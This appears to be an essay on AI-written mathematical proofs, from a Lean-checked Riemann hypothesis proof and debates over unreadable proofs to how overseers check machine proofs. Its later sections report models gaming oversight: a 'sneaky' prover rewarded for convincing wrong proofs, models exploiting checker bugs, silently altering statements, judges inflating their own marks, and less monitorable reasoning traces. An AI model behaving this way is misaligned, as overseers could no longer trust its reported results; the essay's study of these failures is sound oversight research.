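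| Riemann hypothesis | a four-page announcement | 17 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem is like an olympiad problem in that mathematicians already have a proof they understand. A Lean version that nobody reads can make them more certain of the theorem without taking away that understanding. The Riemann hypothesis has no known proof, so if the first one were a Lean proof that nobody could read, mathematicians would have no proof they understood.

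### Why an unread proof may not be enough

DeMillo and Lipton returned to their argument in November 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*, where they argue that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They ask what use such a proof is, even if the definitions and the software are perfect. In their view, a proof is valuable because other people can apply its techniques elsewhere. A Lean certificate supplies one bit of information, verified or not verified.

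DeMillo and Lipton also argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as much human attention as before. A company that releases hundreds of papers at once therefore leaves other people to find out which ones matter. They suggest that it should instead choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions from the audience. This is a demanding test of understanding, and far more practical than asking mathematicians to read everything.

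Reading a proof can be productive even when the proof is wrong. By Euler's formula, the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Hollowing out a smaller cube inside it doubles all three numbers, giving 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. DeMillo and Lipton point out that Euler assumed a solid without holes or cavities, and that mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to work out the right definition. Lean would have rejected a proof of the false general statement, but someone would still have had to find the concept that makes it true.

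The claim about one bit is too strong, though. A formal proof can convey more than its verdict if it contains recognisable ideas. Lean users who read AlphaProof's script for Problem 2 recovered the idea about ab + 1, but they got much less from the script for Problem 6, which works through particular cases. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program (which connects number theory with other fields) and in arithmetic geometry. If so, it should contain plenty for specialists to recognise.

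In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede separate two notions that DeMillo and Lipton treat as one. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could write a long and complicated logical proof without first having the ideas. With AI, a proof can now be logical without being intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a machine that supplies only a logical proof has given an answer without solving the problem.

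De Toffoli and Duede's later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, adds that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through it themselves. No individual can do that with 17 million lines, though anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

Some of this dispute is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof provides certainty, so on their terms the Riemann hypothesis has a logical proof but not yet an intelligible one. DeMillo and Lipton are stricter. They count Lean verification as one of several grounds for rational belief, but by their standard an argument works as a proof only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, which nobody has yet done with Alpöge's code. Neither objection depends on finding a mistake in the code.

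In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes an old preprint of his whose main theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of routine detail or submitted the paper to a journal. Other mathematicians still cited it dozens of times, and its definitions were used in a 700-page book. The preprint was useful because people understood it, even though much of the proof was missing, whereas nobody can yet use the ideas in the Riemann proof, which is complete.

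Bessis thinks the mathematics profession has misrepresented itself by giving its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems, while treating definitions and exposition as worth little or nothing. Outsiders who believe that mathematicians produce only theorems may conclude that a machine that proves theorems has replaced mathematicians.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, explain that understanding also helps mathematicians judge whether a proof is right. Experienced readers form an impression of an argument, which Klowden and Tao call its "smell", before they check the steps. A good proof shows them where the difficulty lies and which part overcomes it. If one sign in a long calculation is wrong, readers who know the strategy can often repair the proof. AI-written proofs weaken this test, because a model can produce text that looks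 like a good proof but contains an absurd mistake.

When Klowden and Tao wrote this in March 2026, they thought deep conjectures were still beyond fully autonomous AI. OpenAI's October results made that view outdated, but the paper's point about strategy still applies. A Lean-checked proof has no wrong signs to repair, but anyone adapting it to a different theorem needs to know which steps depend on which assumptions, as the change from 4d to 5d showed.

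There is no agreed test for whether a proof gives readers understanding. An essay in the Boston Review lists recent attempts by philosophers to define mathematical understanding and finds that no two agree. Some philosophers equate understanding with reconstructing the plan behind a proof, others with being able to reason successfully. A requirement that proofs be understandable is therefore hard to enforce, but people can still observe whether anyone has explained a proof, shortened it or reused its method.

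### What certainty is worth by itself

Ideas without certainty can also hold mathematics back. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about major insights presented without complete proofs. De Toffoli and Duede recall that Jaffe and Quinn used a theorem by Thurston himself as their example and warned that such work could become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Others can't safely build on such a theorem, and few people want to spend years filling in the details of someone else's result.

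Mathematicians may want more certainty even about their own proofs. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a central theorem of his because he was unsure of it. They finished in July 2022. Scholze had insight into his own theorem, but he still considered the formal check worth having.

More recently, on the day that Alpöge released his Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI also appeared. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours several readers, with help from AI models, had pointed out problems in Masullo's argument. His draft may well contain useful ideas, and its readability helped people examine it. But a mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can for now rely only on the Lean version,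 even though it is unreadable.

Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis or one of its generalisations, and a proof of that assumption would turn their conclusions into established theorems. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes back to delete the word "if" from such papers, and that their ideas were valuable whether or not the assumption was true. This is a fair point about the ideas, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the conclusions, because "if the hypothesis holds, then this number is prime" is weaker than "this number is prime".

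The practical benefit can still be small. Results of this kind make it possible to replace some randomised algorithms with versions that are guaranteed to work, but Leech and colleagues observe that the randomised ones are already fast. Tao (2026) made a similar point in a post of 3 September, explaining that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids successfully and that knowing whether the equations can blow up would not radically change what they do. Most of the value of solving such a problem therefore lies in the methods people learn along the way.

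So the value of knowing only that a theorem is true depends on the theorem. This knowledge is very useful when many other results rely on the theorem or when its author has doubts about it. It has little value for a problem that mathematicians chose mainly because they expected to learn from solving it, and almost none for an olympiad problem.

### Whether understanding will follow

Supporters of machine proofs can accept all of this and say that the explanation will come later. Cutts writes that mathematicians are used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is changing this. Astronomers don't complain when a telescope shows them something they can't yet explain. By this analogy, a checked but unexplained theorem gives mathematicians something to work on.

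Some historical evidence suggests that proofs do more than establish that a theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton themselves praise Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proofs. Mathematicians valued it although it made them no more certain that the theorem was true.

But the first proofs of that theorem were readable, so this history doesn't show that people can start from millions of lines of code. The results on fluids are more relevant. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced earlier results in September, Tao (2026) wrote that their arguments contained significant AI input and that the authors had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. Tao grasped some of the key ideas when Buckmaster explained them by phone. By November, a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations had a human-readable paper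 as well as a Lean version. People who understand the subject can evidently turn AI-heavy mathematics into something others can follow, at least when they have worked on it from the start.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that software could search among equivalent versions of a proof for a more comprehensible one. His first candidate for measuring comprehensibility is length, counted relative to a shared library of known concepts. The experiments on shortening Lean proofs are a reason to be cautious about this measure, because the shortest version of a proof can hide the most from a reader.

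A written companion also has to match the proof that Lean checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes result did not match the written one. In such a case, readers may learn something from the written proof, but the Lean check doesn't show whether that proof is correct.

The most serious doubt is whether anyone will want to do the work. In the same post of 3 September, Tao warned that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" a problem as a source of further advances, since people have much less reason to develop new methods once the answer is known. Bessis saw this happen without AI. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. Nobody did, and he blames his announcement for removing the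 incentive.

Tao proposes changing what mathematicians get credit for. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he argued for less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition, refereeing and finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Institutions can encourage this. Huxiu reports that the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis requires publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. These would answer the critics better than another Lean certificate, but OpenAI had not yet given details of the workshops.

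The critics may also be comparing machine proofs with an idealised picture of human ones. Klowden and Tao acknowledge that referees don't always check long papers line by line, except for the most important results. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most are ignored. If a proof had to go through a wide social process to count, most published proofs would not count.

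The social process also survives in a changed form. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that the three authors were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. The day after Alpöge's release fits this description. Dozens of people compiled the code, compared statements and ran rival checkers, and mathematicians accepted the theorem because of that shared effort. They examined the statement and the software instead of the argument, so the process produced confidence without understanding.

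A human paper that nobody reads differs from an unread machine proof in that at least its author understood it. The Riemann proof is somewhere in between. Alpöge guided the work and knows the strategy, although he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Tao considers it an advantage that mathematicians have a human author to ask. They may have no such person to ask about most of OpenAI's October results, which a model produced from a single prompt.

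## What human oversight needs from a machine proof

People rely on theorems every day without knowing why they are true, so a proof can be sufficient for oversight without giving the explanation that mathematicians want. Before anyone acts on a machine's result, someone has to establish that it is correct and that it answers the question they asked. How much they must read depends on the kind of proof.

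### What a person has to read

Lean's kernel checks every step of AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, including steps that experienced users couldn't decipher. A person has to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes without proving.

The statement takes only a few lines, but they need care. A function is aquaesulian if, for every pair a and b, at least one of two equations holds. One way to write this in Lean, where ∀ means "for all" and ∨ means "or", is:

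```lean
∀ a b, f (a + f b) = f a + b ∨ f (f a + b) = a + f b
```

Someone in a hurry might write this instead:

```lean
(∀ a b, f (a + f b) = f a + b) ∨ (∀ a b, f (f a + b) = a + f b)
```

Now the same equation has to hold for every pair, which is a much stronger condition. It doesn't matter which equation, because swapping the names a and b turns each into the other. As in the original problem, f(0) = 0, so setting a = 0 in the first equation gives f(f(b)) = b. Replacing b with f(b) then gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so f(r) + f(−r) = f(0) = 0 for every r, and the answer to the problem becomes 1 instead of 2. Lean would accept a correct proof of this altered statement. At an olympiad, somebody would notice the wrong answer, but an open problem has no official answer to compare it with.

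A formal statement can look right but mean something different from the original problem because of a definition it uses. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Problem 3 of 2025, about bonza functions, requires f(a) to divide bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾. If this were stated in Lean using natural numbers, f(n) = n² would count as bonza, because the second term is never smaller than the first, so the difference is always 0, which every positive whole number divides. Since f(n)/n grows without limit for this function, a prover could correctly show that no constant c bounds f(n)/n for all bonza functions, when the smallest such c in the real problem is 4. Using integers, which include negative numbers, avoids this error.

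The axioms are easier to read because the Lean command `#print axioms` lists them. Most proofs based on mathlib need at most three standard axioms. A gap marked `sorry` appears as an extra entry, and so does any use of `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts a calculation without a kernel check.

An English proof of the bonza problem uses the official statement, so a reader has little to check there. But no kernel has checked the argument, so the reader has to check all three parts of Gemini's solution: the classification of bonza functions, the bound and the example.

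Knowing the correct answer doesn't shorten the work much. Gemini's classification depends on the set S of primes p for which f(p) > 1, and it has to rule out every finite S except the empty set and {2}. Suppose it had overlooked S = {3}. The bound would still come out as 4 and the example would still reach it, so the final answer would be right and the two halves would agree. Only someone who read the paragraph on finite sets, and asked whether it covered all of them, would find the hole. (The missing case is easy to fill. If S = {3}, then f(2) = 1, so 2 would have to leave remainder 1 on division by 3, and it doesn't.)

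### The case for proofs that nobody reads

Some proposals for safe AI depend on this difference between finding a proof and checking it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI only as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules. The hardware would check the proof and block any code without a valid one.

Finding a proof can be described as a search through strings of symbols. It is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With two symbols to choose from, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. If the proof splits into two halves that a prover can find separately, the prover has to search only about two million strings. Checking a proof is easy by comparison. The proof assistant Metamath has a 300-line Python checker whose running time grows only in proportion to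 the proof's length.

People decide the rules, with help from AI, and an AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". The prover can be opaque or even hostile, because a false theorem has no valid proof. A reader of an English proof has no such protection against an author who wants to mislead.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks methods of verification from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof can bring that limit to zero. Level 10 also requires a proof concise enough for people to read, understand and check. According to a footnote, however, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the verifier's "simple" code.

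AlphaProof's script for Problem 6 meets this standard, as do the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the two really hard steps. AI systems have since become very good at producing formal proofs, so writing the rules now looks like the harder part.

### What a checked proof leaves open

The rules for an AI system are much harder to state than an olympiad problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world that a formal definition would need a very detailed model of it. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simpler substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a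 capable system optimises for it.

It also matters who writes the formal statement, because a prover's developers have an interest in a convenient wording. Before the 2025 olympiad, Kevin Buzzard complained in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread opened by Jiang (2025), that AI teams could choose how to formalise a problem and might try several versions until their system made progress on one. An official Lean translation would have helped, but when he suggested one to the organisers he received no reply.

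*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in MathArena's Lean benchmark, an author experienced in Lean reviews whether each formal statement matches the claim in its source paper. The model being tested must then prove the statement, and a tool called Comparator checks that the model hasn't changed the statement's meaning. The latest edition has 53 statements, few enough for one person to review.

A readable proof can help with this part of the job too, which is a reason to want level 10 after all. A readable proof of the faulty version of the bonza problem would repeatedly use the fact that everything divides 0, and a person who saw this would suspect the statement at once. This would be easy to miss in a script full of automatic tactics.

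The checking process can also have faults. In Jiang's thread, Joseph Myers wrote that confirming that a Lean file really contains a valid proof of the right theorem is "more complicated than one might hope". He added that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training. The kernel is small, which makes it easier to trust than a long proof, but users still have to examine everything around it, including the software that reads the file, translates it for the kernel and reports the result. Running several independent checkers, as people did for the Riemann proof, makes it less likely that one bug decides the outcome.

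Even a valid proof of the right statement covers only that statement. AlphaProof's script proves a fact about functions of rational numbers, not about how AlphaProof would behave in another setting. A proof about an AI system's actions would depend on a "world model", a mathematical description of how those actions affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in that model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof that the system always obeys its rules supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it obeys them in the real world. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

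They therefore want people to be able to understand and audit the world model. Their proposal removes the need for a readable proof but makes readable assumptions more important. For Problem 6 the assumptions fit in a few lines. For a household robot, one of their examples, the assumptions would have to describe many kinds of homes and the people living in them.

### Graders as overseers

We can trust an English proof only as much as we trust the people or models who check it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of how reliable these checkers are. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, marked 5,062 machine-written proofs of 1,010 competition problems as correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 of 7 points.

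Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 0.05, so each judge misjudged about one proof in 20. This figure is probably too low because it assumes the judges' errors are independent. When both judges miss a well-hidden error, they agree, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

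Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Such errors can be very small. In one example from the corpus, DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a quantity S is at least 3 − T/3 and that T is at least 3, and it concluded that S is at least 2. But 3 − T/3 shrinks as T grows, so it is at most 2 and the conclusion doesn't follow. Each formula looks reasonable, so a tired reader could easily accept the step.

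Dekoninck and colleagues then tested language models as judges, by comparing their verdicts with the human ones:

| Judge | Mostly school-level proofs, one verdict | Same proofs, majority of five verdicts | Undergraduate-level proofs, one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (agreement with a second human) | 90.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% |
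| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | – |

Only 36% of the school-level proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's score. GPT-5 did about as well as a person. These models are from 2025, and current ones are probably better judges. Giving the tested models an official solution for comparison made little difference, and three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs.

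The study shows less about unreadable proofs, because judges could decline to mark a solution that they found too complex or convoluted. The 90.4% therefore describes only proofs that people were willing to mark, and nobody knows how accurate the judges would have been on the rest. The marking rules also put the burden of justifying steps on the writer. If a proof called a step trivial and the reason wasn't immediately obvious, judges had to mark the proof incorrect, on the assumption that the model could not justify the step.

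Without such a rule, graders must decide how much benefit of the doubt to give a hard-to-read proof. One participant in Jiang's thread couldn't understand OpenAI's 2025 solutions and thought their score depended on "how charitable the grader is". Jiang, who had skimmed some of the same solutions without checking them, liked the style and found it clear. Myers explained that at the IMO, leaders try to find merit in doubtful passages while coordinators make sure vague claims don't earn marks. A company that marks its own model's proofs has no coordinators to challenge its reading.

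Checking a final answer is much easier than checking a proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes an automatic grader for each task. The answer grader agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions. The proof grader was a reasonable stand-in for experts, but the paper still uses human marks for its main results because the automatic grader was "not yet a perfect substitute". It also warns that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. In the Open Proof Corpus, OpenAI's o3 found about as many right answers as Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of problems, but when a valid proof was required, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

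Having experts read proofs is expensive, particularly for research. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test for which organisers paid specialists to spend two days at Harvard reviewing AI solutions. Lauren Williams, a mathematician involved in the test, called grading such a solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

A model can reduce this work by reporting when it has failed. The models in the Open Proof Corpus did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114. *Beyond Benchmarks* later asked models to prove false research-level statements. GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and wrote that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

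Other recent models are less dependable. On the October 2026 questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, while a model that always declined to answer would have scored 66.7%. Models lose points in this test by claiming a proof or by changing the statement, without saying so, into one they can prove. An English proof can therefore prove the wrong statement, just as a Lean proof can, and a grader has to compare the statement the model proved with the one it was given.

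### Rewriting proofs before grading them

The style of a proof can affect its mark even when the grader is a machine. MathArena faced this problem when it used language models to judge models' proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that such judges can favour their own output and have other systematic biases. A judge that recognises its own style in a proof might give that proof a higher mark.

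According to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, MathArena rewrote every solution to remove stylistic differences before GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 marked it. If the three marks were within two points, the lowest one counted. Marks of 7, 6 and 5 would give a 5, so a judge could not raise a solution's score by being generous. If the marks were further apart, people decided the score. Human checks changed the final marks of only three solutions, by at most two points.

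Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 still gave their own solutions inflated marks. Either the rewriting left traces of the original style, or style was only part of the problem. The Open Proof Corpus suggests another cause: a model that makes a mistake while writing a proof may well repeat it while checking the proof. Rewording the proof would not prevent that. Judges from different developers should help more, provided they don't share weaknesses.

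Once a proof has been rewritten, its mark no longer reflects how hard the original was to follow. Overseers who have to read original proofs still need to know how difficult they are to follow.

### Rewarding proofs that convince

Graders' mistakes matter more when developers use the grades for training. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones. If 36% of a model's attempts are correct, about one in 12 accepted proofs is incorrect. On very hard problems, perhaps only 2% of attempts are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader would then accept 19 correct proofs and 49 incorrect ones, so most of the rewards would go to incorrect proofs. Training makes a model more likely to repeat what earned a reward, including the features that made those 49 proofs look right.

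The "sneaky" prover in OpenAI's prover-verifier games learned to write convincing but incorrect proofs because it was rewarded for them. Ordinary training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Clear writing would then be weaker evidence of a sound argument, since the model would have learned to write clearly whether or not the argument was sound.

The Open Proof Corpus contains a milder version of this pressure. For each problem, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. Without selection, 26% of its proofs were correct, and the best method of selection raised this to 47%. More than half of the winning proofs were still wrong, some because none of the eight was correct. This experiment only selected among finished proofs, so it can't show what happens when a model learns from the verdicts.

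Some models already had persuasive habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 of its solutions, many of which had nothing to do with geometry, including one about contestants queueing for a restaurant. The citations appeared where the model seemed to be stuck. A reader who assumed that a precise reference must be relevant would have missed the gap in the proof.

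Training against Lean is safer in this respect because a convincing style doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. A model might still learn to exploit a bug in the checking process, as Myers warned. But once someone finds and fixes the bug, a computer can recheck every earlier proof, whereas correcting for a human grader's blind spot would mean reading the proofs again.

### The proof and the reasoning behind it

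A finished proof leaves out most of the work that led to it. A reader can check the example at the end of Gemini's bonza solution without learning whether the model found it by theory, by trying small cases, or by remembering something similar. AlphaProof's scripts contain only the tactics that worked, and human mathematicians leave out their false starts too.

How a model produced a proof matters when people treat the proof as evidence about the model, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. A model that solved a problem and one that recalled a published solution could produce the same text and receive the same seven points, but only the first has shown that it can solve a new problem. Clear prose doesn't help readers tell the two apart, and rewriting the proof for readability could remove the few clues in the original.

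Researchers read a model's reasoning trace to learn what it was doing, but traces may become less informative. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A mathematical proof can be checked even if the trace is useless. Most tasks people give AI systems don't produce a proof, so an uninformative trace would leave an overseer with much less to check.
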